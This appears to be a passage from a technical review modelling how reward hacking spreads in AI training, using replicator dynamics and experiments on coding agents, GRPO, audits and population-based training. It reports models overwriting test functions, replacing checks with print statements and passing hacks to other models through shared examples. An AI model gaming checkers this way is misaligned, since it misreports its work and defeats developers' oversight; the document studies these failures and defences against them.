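In distillation and data sharing, a member can acquire a hack from another while keeping its own weights as the starting point. The replicator equation needs an extra term for this. Suppose each honest member meets others at random, and would adopt the hack at rate b if everyone it met were hacking. When hackers are a share x of the population, an honest member converts at rate bx. Honest members make up 1 − x, so contact adds bx(1 − x) to the hack's growth:

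dx/dt = sx(1 − x) + bx(1 − x) = (s + b)x(1 − x).

As before, s is the hack's advantage in copying. If hacking members also become honest through contact, b is the difference between the two conversion rates.

A hack can now spread even if it lowers the selection score. With s = −0.1 and b = 0.3, its log-odds rise by 0.2 per unit of time, so it grows from 1% to half the population in 23 units. If b were below 0.1, the hack would die out. The log-odds still follow a straight line, but its slope is now s + b, so a researcher can't tell from the plot how much of the growth comes from selection. The researcher can work this out from a record of who copied whom, because spread by contact belongs to the Price equation's term for changes within lineages, not the one for copying.

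Contact differs from mutation in needing a hack that already exists. At x = 0 the contact term is zero, whereas the mutation term u(1 − x) is at its largest. Together they can do considerably more than either alone. When selection penalised the hack by 0.2 and training produced it at a rate of 0.05, the hack settled at 25% of the population. In general, a penalty of size p gives

x = u/(p − b),

so contact at b = 0.1 doubles the share to 50%. At b = 0.15 or more, the hack takes over despite the penalty.

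### An experiment on transmission between agents

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured contact of this kind directly in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained hacking models, called source agents, and then let other models read the source agents' work.

The training had three stages. Open-weight models first read about 47,000 synthetic documents about coding environments, which mentioned ways to cheat a test and described them as misaligned. The models then went through ordinary instruction tuning, with references to hacking filtered out. Finally, they did 500 steps of reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, with a checker that the submitted code could manipulate. All four models learned to hack, although their instructions in the last stage didn't mention hacking. Hu and colleagues chose two as sources. One, based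 on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly interfered with how the checker reported results. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, mostly stopped the tests before they could fail.

The targets were fourteen models that had not gone through this training. Each received three, five or ten of a source's passing programs for other problems, presented as a team's earlier successes, and then wrote its own program for a new problem. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the flawed checker and failed a stricter one. They inspected 400 of the programs they had counted as hacks, and all of them were.

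The first two columns of figures show the percentage of hacked programs after a target read ten examples. The last column comes from a separate shared-memory test, in which source and target worked on the same problems for 12 rounds and the target could consult both models' past programs and results.

| Target | Ten examples, Qwen source | Ten examples, Gemma source | Shared memory, Qwen source |
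|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 28.7 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
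| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 76.7 | 19.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Relatedness gave no advantage here. The target built on the same model as the Qwen source hacked in only 0.6% of programs, while the much stronger Claude-Opus-4.7 hacked in 84.9%. A target has to recognise the exploit, be able to reproduce it and be willing to use it, so a low rate can mean either weak ability or good alignment. Weak ability is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's low rate, because it is a very capable model.

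Sources trained without the documents, or without the reinforcement learning, passed on almost no hacking, with rates of at most 2.1%. A low rate on the first attempt also did not rule out hacking on later ones. With the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 hacked in up to 25% of cases where it had failed a problem and could revise its program after seeing the test output.

Hacks could also pass between models through plans in plain language. When the Qwen source planned solutions for other models to write, all the target models tested hacked on some problems. Llama-3.3-70B hacked on 41% of problems when the source could revise its plans. When Llama read the source's code instead, it hacked in at most 1.3% of cases, even if it could revise its own program after a failure.

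Hu and colleagues then built chains in which the first model saw the original source's work and each later model read only the passing programs of the model before it. Across all the problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On problems that the model solved honestly at most half the time, hacking persisted to the end of some chains, and hacking by Gemini-3.1-Pro increased along chains that began with the Gemma source.

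The hack also changed as it spread. Later programs contained more comments justifying the exploit, and these became more persuasive. After six steps, ten examples from such a chain induced Qwen3-235B to hack in 87.1% of programs, compared with 15.6% for the original Gemma source. In the equation's terms, a new variant of the hack with a higher b had arisen.

### The propagation factor

Hu and colleagues explain when a rare hack grows along a chain. Suppose a small fraction x of one model's passing programs are hacks, and the next model reads k of them, chosen at random. The chance that it reads a hacked program is about kx. If it then hacks with probability θ₁, about kθ₁x of its attempts are hacks. With no hacked examples to read, it passes without hacking in a fraction u₀ of attempts, where u₀ is a success rate and not the mutation rate u. The share of hacks among its passing programs is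 therefore about Rx, where

R = kθ₁/u₀.

For example, suppose a model reads five programs and adopts a hack 4% of the time after seeing one. If it succeeds honestly on half of its attempts, R = 5 × 0.04/0.5 = 0.4, and hacks fall from 1% of passing programs to 0.4% at the next step. If it succeeds honestly on only a tenth, R = 2 and hacks rise to about 2%. The adoption rate is the same in both cases, but fewer honest programs pass on harder problems, so hacks make up a larger share of the programs that pass. For rare hacks, the natural logarithm of R corresponds to s + b, with time measured in steps of the chain.

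This formula applies only while hacks are rare. A model might ignore one hacked example but copy the hack after seeing four, so a hack with R below one can still spread if it starts from a large enough share. The formula also applies only if the model never hacks without having seen an example.

Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini-3.1-Pro on hard problems when the hacked examples included justifications, and below one when they did not. They also tested dilution by adding honest solutions to the candidate programs at each step. The formula predicted that hacking would stop growing once the added solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacking grew with no added solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%.

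Review can also reduce R if it accepts a smaller share of hacks than of honest programs. If a reviewer accepts 30% of hacks and 90% of other passing programs, an R of 2 falls to about 0.67. When Hu and colleagues asked models to review their own code before submission, every model submitted fewer hacks, but most still submitted some. Every separate reviewer also reduced hacking, several of them to almost nothing, though the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they knew the program had passed the tests, so a flawed checker can also make review less effective.

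### Context and weights

The hacks in this experiment spread through context, the text a model reads before it answers, and the targets' weights never changed. When Hu and colleagues gave Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash only honest examples, neither model hacked. A hack acquired from context may therefore disappear when that text is removed, whereas in population-based training a member that copies a hacking donor's weights keeps the hack regardless of its context.

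Members in standard population-based training don't read each other's work, so b is zero and R doesn't measure how fast copying spreads a hack. But the experiment shows that b can be large for capable models, which matters if developers let members share solutions, plans or memory during training. Imitating a hack once would give a member the first attempt that reinforcement learning needs. That attempt would earn a high training reward, and the next gradient update would make the hack more likely even without the example. Hu and colleagues didn't train their targets, so how often this would happen is unknown. In evolutionary program search, where language models read earlier programs and rewrite them, a hack can spread without any change to the weights.

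## Experiments on single training runs

The replicator equation also describes competition inside a single network. When a language model answers the same prompt many times, it may produce honest solutions, exploits of the checker and failed attempts. Each kind of answer is a variant, and its share is the probability that the model gives it. Training on rewards changes these shares much as copying does in a population, except that all the variants depend on one set of weights.

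### Learning as selection among answers

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a rule for a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions. If the learner chooses action i and earns a payoff rᵢ between 0 and 1, it moves the action's probability pᵢ a fraction αrᵢ of the way towards 1 and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. The expected change in pᵢ is αpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the learner's expected payoff. This is the replicator equation with step size α. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that the learner's path follows the equation as the steps become small.

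A neural network adjusts weights, not probabilities, so the match depends on how the weights move. In the simplest case each kind of answer has its own weight θᵢ, and the softmax formula sets its probability pᵢ to e^θᵢ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all kinds. The log-ratio of two probabilities is then θᵢ − θⱼ. Ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward r̄ changes each weight at the rate

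dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The factor pᵢ appears because the model seldom gives a rare answer and so seldom learns from it. Natural-gradient ascent measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities instead of the weights, which removes that factor:

dθᵢ/dt = rᵢ − r̄.

The log-ratio of two kinds of answer then changes at rᵢ − rⱼ, as in the replicator equation. Under ordinary gradient ascent it changes at pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄), so common answers respond faster to reward than rare ones. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2020), Daniel Hennes and colleagues at DeepMind changed the usual neural network update so that it follows the replicator equation, which helps a network return to actions it has almost stopped taking.

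Most training of language models uses something closer to the ordinary gradient. Rad, Filom and colleagues analysed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model answers each prompt several times, in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

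Their two-variant equation takes only a few steps to derive. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, and let a single weight z set its log-odds. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. If correct answers earn d more than wrong ones on average, the gradient of the reward with respect to z is therefore −p(1 − p)d. Gradient ascent moves z in proportion to this, and converting the change in z back into a change in p brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time:

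dp/dt = −η[p(1 − p)]² d,

where η is the learning rate. The replicator equation has the same sign and the same rest points but only one factor of p(1 − p).

The extra factor makes a large difference to a rare hack. In the coding example, a hack following the replicator equation grows from 1% to half of the answers in about 15 time units, or 23 if it starts at 0.1%. Under the ordinary gradient with η = 1, the same growth takes about 360 units from 1% and 3,400 from 0.1%. Changing the learning rate would rescale both times, but a hack that starts ten times rarer would still take more than nine times as long. The hack would stay very rare for most of that time and then rise steeply, so an apparently sudden onset doesn't require a change in the verifier or the training method.

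Rad and colleagues also describe an update that gives the replicator equation when the steps are small. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Population-based training does the same calculation if it copies donors in proportion to an exponential of their scores.

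### Random errors in the verifier

A verifier can err by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues combine the two error rates in Youden's index,

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

where the true-positive rate is the fraction of correct answers that the verifier accepts and the false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, J is simply the average payoff of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. After GRPO's division by the standard deviation σ, the equation becomes

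dp/dt = −η(J/σ)[p(1 − p)]².

Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At J = 0, their share changes only through the randomness of sampling a limited number of answers, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight programs per problem. The researchers ran each program against a set of tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random to set the error rate. Training lasted 1,410 steps, with five runs at each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems on the first attempt.

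| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The outcome reverses at the point the equation predicts. A verifier that accepted 70% of wrong programs still improved the model, because it accepted every correct one.

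The equation predicts speed less reliably. A J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while a J of 0.3 added only two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the failing model wrote longer programs that ran past the length limit, which the training software automatically gave zero reward. That would have added false rejections and lowered J further.

The two settings with J = 0.3 also differ, which Rad and colleagues connect to their formulas for late training. But those formulas favour the setting with no false rejections, which did worse. The factor σ explains the difference better. At a success rate of 12.8%, the reward's standard deviation is about 0.19 when the verifier rejects 70% of correct programs and 0.44 when it accepts 70% of wrong ones. The equation therefore predicts initial progress about 2.3 times as fast in the first setting, roughly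 in line with the measured gains of 3.2 and 1.8 points.

Rad and colleagues also predict that every run with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy, with errors affecting only how long it takes. All the runs with a positive J improved, but the noisier ones were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't settle whether they would have caught up.

The experiments set the KL penalty to zero. This penalty, common in language-model training, discourages a model from moving away from a fixed reference model. In the equations, a nonzero penalty prevents either correct or wrong answers from taking over completely. When J is negative, the share of wrong answers settles above the reference model's but below 100%, because the penalty keeps restoring correct answers, much as reverse mutation does.

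### An exploit that beats correct work

A reward hack succeeds because the verifier reliably accepts it, whereas random verifier errors don't favour any particular wrong answer. Because J averages over all wrong answers, it can hide such an exploit among many ordinary failures.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 20% use an exploit and 60% are ordinary failures. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers, all of the exploits and none of the failures. That means it accepts a quarter of all wrong answers, so J is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, which is well on the learning side of the boundary in the two-variant analysis. Under the replicator equation, correct answers and exploits both displace the failures, but exploits also gain on correct answers because the verifier accepts them more often. The log odds of an exploit against a correct answer rise by 0.1 per unit of time.

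| Time | Correct | Exploit | Failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.65 |
| 3.3 | 39% | 55% | 6% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 30 | 5% | 95% | 0% | −0.10 |

The verifier never changes in this example. J falls because the exploit makes up a growing share of the wrong answers. Under the replicator equation, the share c of correct answers grows at exactly c(1 − c)J, so correctness peaks when J reaches zero. The sign of J shows whether correctness is currently rising or falling, but J doesn't predict its later course unless the mix of wrong answers stays the same.

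Rad and colleagues analyse models with many kinds of correct and wrong answer, but they assume that the verifier accepts every wrong kind equally often. Their result that a positive J eliminates wrong answers depends on this assumption. Before introducing it, they give a more general equation for the ordinary gradient, in which each kind can have its own acceptance rate. Under this equation, the exploit in the table would indeed keep gaining on correct work.

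Starting shares matter more in a single training run than in the replicator equation. The exploit grows relative to correct answers only if its share, multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, is larger than the same product for correct answers. If the exploit started at 1% instead of 20%, with failures making up the difference, the average reward would be 0.19 and the products would be about 0.008 for the exploit and 0.14 for correct answers. Correct answers would then become far more common than the exploit despite their lower reward. In the replicator equation, the exploit would still win eventually, but so slowly that a real training run might end first.

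### Why equal rewards do not preserve the ratio

If an exploit and a correct answer earn exactly the same reward, the replicator equation predicts that their ratio never changes. The experiment by Moya and colleagues shows that this prediction can fail badly inside one network.

In the task used by Moya and colleagues, each prompt gives a table of rules and six digits. The model has to replace each digit with a pair of digits and report the 12-digit result. The verifier checks only the last two digits. The prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten include at least one error, so copying the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer. The researchers first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on examples of correct, hacked and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 answers per round, and repeated this second stage with five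 random seeds.

Before GRPO, 30.5% of the model's test attempts were correct and 39.1% were hacks. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of attempts, but only 2.2% of all attempts were correct and 97.2% were hacks. If the ratio of correct answers to hacks had stayed constant, about 44% of attempts would have been correct at that acceptance rate.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the ordinary gradient. Moya and colleagues work out the case of one prompt with a separate weight for each kind of answer. The log-ratio of hacks to correct answers then changes at

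(1 − a)(p_H − p_G),

where a is the fraction of answers that the verifier accepts, and p_H and p_G are the probabilities of a hack and a correct answer. Whichever is more common gains on the other, because the model practises it more. Rad and colleagues found the same effect among different kinds of correct answer, where the one that starts out most common displaces the rest. Under the natural gradient, they note, only sampling noise would change the ratio.

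Hacks had a head start in the language-model run, so this effect favoured them, but it was fairly small. If every prompt had started with the average mix of answers and each kind of answer had had its own weight, correctness would have been about 28% by the time acceptance reached 99.4%. This estimate is rough because the run used an optimiser that rescales gradients, but it is far above the measured 2.2%. Shared weights probably account for most of the remaining difference.

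In a real network, an update that makes one kind of answer more likely also changes the others. Moya and colleagues describe this with a vector s for each kind of answer, which points in the direction of weight change that raises its log-probability fastest. If q is the hacked fraction of accepted answers, its log-odds change at

a(1 − a)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²],

where H, G and N stand for hacked, correct and rejected answers. They call the first term in the brackets correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the change that separates correct answers from rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term, hack bias, reflects the hacks' own contribution to the reward gradient. It is never negative, and it grows with q if the vectors stay the same.

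Moya and colleagues built a small artificial problem in which they could set both terms. Each answer has several numerical features, and the model learns one weight per feature. On average, the first two features are (1, 1) for hacks, (1, −1) for correct answers and (0, m) for rejected ones, so the first feature separates accepted answers from rejected ones and the second separates hacks from correct work. At the start, leakage equals −2(1 + m) and hack bias equals 4q. With hacks making up 30% of accepted answers, changing only the rejected answers produced three different outcomes:

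| Second feature of rejected answers (m) | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rises briefly, then falls |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Keeps rising |

In the first row, the rejected answers have an even lower value of the second feature than the correct ones. Moving away from them raises the weight on that feature, which favours hacks. In the last row, moving away from the rejected answers lowers that weight, which favours correct work. The starting shares and the rewards are the same in every row, so the replicator equation can't explain the difference.

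With m = −0.5, the sum is positive at the start only if hacks make up more than a quarter of accepted answers. Correctness kept rising in runs that began with 10% hacks, rose and then fell in runs that began with 30%, and fell throughout in runs that began with 50%. Shared weights can therefore create something like an invasion barrier even when both kinds of answer receive the same reward, though the barrier can move as training changes the vectors.

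Separate networks don't interfere with each other in this way. When one member of a population learns a hack, the other members' weights stay the same until they copy that member's weights. The replicator equation therefore suits competition between networks better than competition between answers inside a single network.

### What an audit adds

Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer who knows some accepted answers are hacks still can't reliably tell from the verifier's record which ones they are. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, and only one kind is correct. The training record is the same whichever kind is correct. If it is B, a monitor that labels A as correct is wrong, and a training adjustment that suppresses B removes correct work instead of hacks. No adjustment based on the record alone can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct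 answers.

The same limit applies to a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. The penalty restricts how much hacking can change. If the divergence is at most 0.02, for instance, the probability of a hack can differ from the reference model's by at most 10 percentage points. But the penalty is the same whether hacking increases or decreases, so it also discourages removing hacks the reference model already has. All these results concern guarantees that hold however accepted answers are divided into correct and hacked, so outside knowledge of the task can still help.

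Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate how each weight affects the probability of hacking, and then adjust the weights to lower it. If they audit only a quarter of accepted answers, they count each hack they find four times to make up for hacks in the answers they didn't audit.

Lowering the probability of a hack can also lower that of a correct answer, because both depend on the same weights. Projected audit correction therefore removes the part of the adjustment that would change the verifier's acceptance rate. To a first approximation, the total acceptance rate then stays the same, so the probability of a correct answer rises by as much as the probability of a hack falls. The adjustment must still be strong enough to outweigh the pressure towards hacking from the verifier's rewards.

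The digit-replacement task gave these results on test prompts:

| Training | Correct | Hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, half audited | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
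| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers kept nearly all of the benefit and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. The projection sped up training but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

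The task was favourable to audits because every audit was correct, there was essentially one hack to suppress, and the model already gave correct answers almost a third of the time. The model's existing accuracy matters because if an audit reveals a hack on a problem the model can't solve, there is no correct answer for training to reinforce.

### A hack that failed, faded and returned

Moya and colleagues taught their model the hack before reinforcement learning began, so their experiment doesn't show how a model discovers one. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied how two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, discover a hack. They used GRPO to train the models on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the function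 that ran the tests, although they were never prompted to.

Hacking went through three phases:

1. For about the first ten steps, many answers rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The new tests still checked the program's output, and the model's own program couldn't pass them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
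3. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with statements that simply printed a message. These rewrites passed, and successful hacking dominated the rest of training.

Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds. Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest work earned too little reward in the second phase. They first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving these and never went back to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. They then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. Lower limits shortened the second phase and made successful hacking appear earlier in both models. The second test is stronger evidence, because easier problems change much else besides the supply of reward.

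This agrees with the replicator model of a hack competing with a skill that is still developing. A correct program and a successful rewrite both earn 3.5, so their average payoffs differ because the attempts succeed at different rates. If honest attempts succeed 10% of the time and otherwise only compile, they earn 0.8 on average, while a rewrite that always works earns 3.5.

The fall and return of hacking could also come from treating two exploits as one variant, as in the earlier example of a crude exploit and an effective one. Wu and Tang instead favour the explanation that the models learned what a passing output looks like by trying to solve problems during the second phase. If selection alone caused the return, a few answers in the first ten steps should already have used the printing trick, whereas if the models learned the trick later, it should have been absent or much rarer in those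 steps.

Wu and Tang also looked for signs of hacking in the models' internal activity. They compared this activity on pairs of sentences that differed in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference as a "shortcut" direction. The sentences had nothing to do with programming, but activity along this direction rose with the hacking rate during training. This activity separated hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Similar directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

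Wu and Tang then used the shortcut score to reduce the reward. An answer lost reward in proportion to how many standard deviations its score was above its group's average. They report that this suppressed hacking more robustly than altering the model's activity while it wrote its answers. In the replicator equation, the penalty lowers the hack's payoff, as an audit does, but nobody has to check the program.

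Comparing each answer with its group makes the penalty depend on how common the hack is. Suppose all hacks in a group have the same shortcut score and all other answers share a lower one. With the setting Wu and Tang used in their main experiments, each hack would lose 2√((1 − x)/x), where x is the hack's share of the group. At a share of 20%, it would lose 4 and end up with −0.5, below the 0.8 for honest attempts. At 80%, it would lose only 1 and keep 2.5, and if every answer were a hack, the penalty would disappear. The penalty should therefore create an invasion barrier, a share that hacks must exceed before they can spread, so developers would do best to apply it from the start of training.

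### From one run to a population

A single run measures how training changes a network's behaviour, which is what the mutation terms in the population equations describe. It can't measure the effect of copying, because copying acts on differences between networks. Repeating a run with several random seeds shows how large those differences are likely to be.

In the experiment by Moya and colleagues, the great majority of answers were hacks by the end of all five GRPO runs without audits. If those five networks had formed a population, copying among them at the end would have changed little, since all five were already hacking. Copying matters more when some members learn a hack much earlier than others, or when some never learn it.

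Suppose eight networks, if trained separately, would each start hacking successfully at a random step between 25 and 61. On average they would start at step 43, but the earliest would start at about step 29. If the hack put that network at the top of the ranking, the others could copy it long before they would have found the hack themselves.

Copying could also delay the hack or prevent it. In Wu and Tang's second phase, members that solved more problems would have scored higher and become donors. Their skill might then have spread through the population before any member found the printing trick, and Phi's training on easier problems shows that a model with enough honest reward may never return to hacking. Single runs can't show which effect would be stronger, because that depends on whether copying starts to spread the skill before one member finds a working hack.

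## Experiments on populations of networks

Unlike single training runs, experiments on populations can measure the effect of copying. In these experiments, copying high-scoring members has usually raised the population's performance. Researchers have rarely designed them to study reward hacking, so most of the evidence on hacking is indirect.

### The first population experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues compared each population with an equal number of networks that had random hyperparameters and never copied each other. On DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, copying raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. It raised the score from 147% to 181% on four Atari games and from 36% to 39% on six small StarCraft II tasks.

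The benefit of copying depended on population size. With ten members, copying lowered the score in two of the four Atari games, but with 20, 40 or 80 it raised the score in all four. On Amidar, for example, a population of ten scored 1,511 with copying and 1,742 without it, while a population of 80 scored 3,018 with copying and 2,055 without it. Jaderberg and colleagues explain that copying is greedy, so a small population loses its variety and can get stuck in a local optimum. The replicator equation can't predict this effect because it doesn't include population size.

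Another experiment, on four DeepMind Lab tasks, compared populations of 20 whose members copied only weights, only hyperparameters, or both. Copying both beat independent training on all four tasks, copying only weights did so on two, and copying only hyperparameters did so on one. A hack is in the weights, so if members copied only hyperparameters, it would stay with the member that learned it.

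### Why a common ancestor is weak evidence

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for a population of image generators and a population of Atari agents. In both, every final network descended from a single initial network. Enough copying will produce this result even if all members are equally good, because copying can eliminate a founder's line but never bring one back. The result therefore doesn't show that the founder was better than the rest. Jaderberg and colleagues give the same explanation, and add that several large families survived for a long time before one prevailed.

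It is possible to estimate how much copying this takes. Suppose all n members are equally good, and each copy overwrites one random member with another. Now trace the final members' ancestry backwards. While k separate ancestors remain, each copy has a probability of k(k − 1)/[n(n − 1)] of joining two of them. Adding up the average waiting times from k = n down to k = 2 gives

(n − 1)² copies.

By chance, a population of eight needs about 49 copies before all its members descend from a single ancestor, and a population of 45 needs about 1,900. The image-generator population had 45 members and made up to 200 comparisons per member. If a fifth of the members copied a donor each time, there would have been up to about 1,800 copies, so luck alone could have produced a single ancestor in roughly the time the run lasted.

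Lasting differences between members would speed this up, but the tree doesn't show whether those differences were skills or hacks. The founder was an untrained network, so any hack must have arisen later, possibly in several branches. A population with one founder could have no members that hack, or only members that hack. To follow a hack, researchers would have to test the networks along the branches for it.

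### Population-based training of language models

Xu and colleagues trained eight learners on each of four benchmarks. Two were Enigmata's puzzles and Nemotron's mixed questions. In the other two, AppWorld and Gaia2, a model acts as a personal assistant with simulated email, calendar and contacts. Each learner trained a small adapter on a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, or 9 billion for Gaia2. For comparison, they also ran eight independent learners with the same computing resources, so extra computation can't explain the population's advantage.

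Hyperparameters affect how long each training step takes, so learners progress at different speeds. Each learner therefore compares its latest score with the scores its peers had after the same running time or less.

Only learners in the bottom quarter, which means two out of eight, can change course under the normal rule. What they do depends on how far they trail the best peer:

- If the gap exceeds both the standard deviation of the scores and 5% of the best score, the learner copies a donor.
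- If the gap is smaller but still exceeds both a tenth of the standard deviation and 2% of the best score, the learner keeps its weights and changes some hyperparameters.
- Otherwise it continues unchanged.

For example, suppose the best learner scores 80% and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. The thresholds are then 4 points and 1.6 points. A weak learner that scores 75% copies a donor, one that scores 77% changes only its hyperparameters, and one that scores 79% carries on. If seven equally good learners score 77% and a hack raises the eighth's score to 80%, copying doesn't spread the hack, whereas the replicator equation predicts that it will take over.

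A donor can also be an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of a network). The system keeps every evaluated checkpoint for the whole run, and a learner picks its donor at random from the top three current learners and up to ten earlier checkpoints that scored at least as well as the current best. A hack can therefore return after every current learner has lost it, which cannot happen in the replicator equation.

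Stored checkpoints can also preserve lucky scores. On Enigmata, each evaluation used two attempts at each of 229 puzzles, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 2 points. A checkpoint with a lucky score remains eligible as a donor until the current best score exceeds that score.

After a learner copies a donor's weights and mixes the donor's hyperparameters with its own, it changes each hyperparameter with a probability of 20% in the main experiments. Numerical hyperparameters change by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.5.

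The population did better than the independent learners on all four benchmarks. The table gives average test scores for three of them over the last fifth of training. "Weakest" means the learner with the lowest validation score, the score that determines copying.

| Benchmark | Independent, average | Population, average | Independent, weakest | Population, weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4% | 77.6% | 73.0% | 77.0% |
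| Nemotron | 49.3% | 60.6% | 44.5% | 60.9% |
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 77.0% | 84.7% | 65.1% | 80.4% |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 56.8% | 63.2% | 42.1% | 67.2% |

The weakest learners gained the most, because copying makes members more alike. When Xu and colleagues repeated the Nemotron comparison with the 9-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation among learners was 3.4 points without copying and 0.6 with it. If a hack appears, copying may spread it to the whole population, leaving no member without it for comparison. Among eight independent runs, some may never learn the hack, and a developer can compare them with those that did.

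Other experiments tested how much of the gain came from copying. On Nemotron, learners that changed their hyperparameters during training but never copied each other averaged 52.2%, so copying accounted for about 8 of the 11 points gained. New independent learners trained with the population's final settings did better than the original independent learners but worse than the population. A second population with a different random seed scored 59.8%, close to the original population's 60.6%.

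The eight-member Enigmata population made 82 copies over its full run. That is well above 49, the average number of copies after which chance alone would leave all members descended from one founder. The comparison is approximate because some copies came from old checkpoints.

### Whether a test set would expose a hack

Xu and colleagues used a validation set to decide which networks to copy and a separate test set only to report results. Both sets use the same checker, so a hack that exploits the checker on new tasks would raise both scores, and the higher test score would look like independent confirmation that the model had improved.

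Xu and colleagues found flaws in Enigmata besides the arithmetic checkers that accepted forbidden operators. Errors in the program that generated its sliding-tile puzzles left about half the boards with no solution. A model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the points, on new boards as well as old ones. In the crossword puzzles, 84.8% of the clue–answer pairs used for evaluation also appeared in the training data, so the test would have rewarded memorisation too.

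Xu and colleagues removed the crosswords and corrected the other flaws before the population experiments. They trained only independent learners on the uncorrected version, so their results don't show how quickly copying would have spread these shortcuts.

On Gaia2, part of the checker was a language model, the same Qwen3.5-9B that the learners started from. It judged whether the agent's actions matched a reference solution, and its verdicts affected the training reward, the validation score and the test score. Xu and colleagues don't report that any learner fooled the judge, but if one had, all three would have risen.

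The Enigmata population could also adjust how often each learner practised each of the 35 puzzle families, while the validation set stayed fixed. If one family had a flawed checker, a learner that practised that family more would probably find the exploit sooner and score higher. Its copies would inherit the exploit and often the practice schedule.

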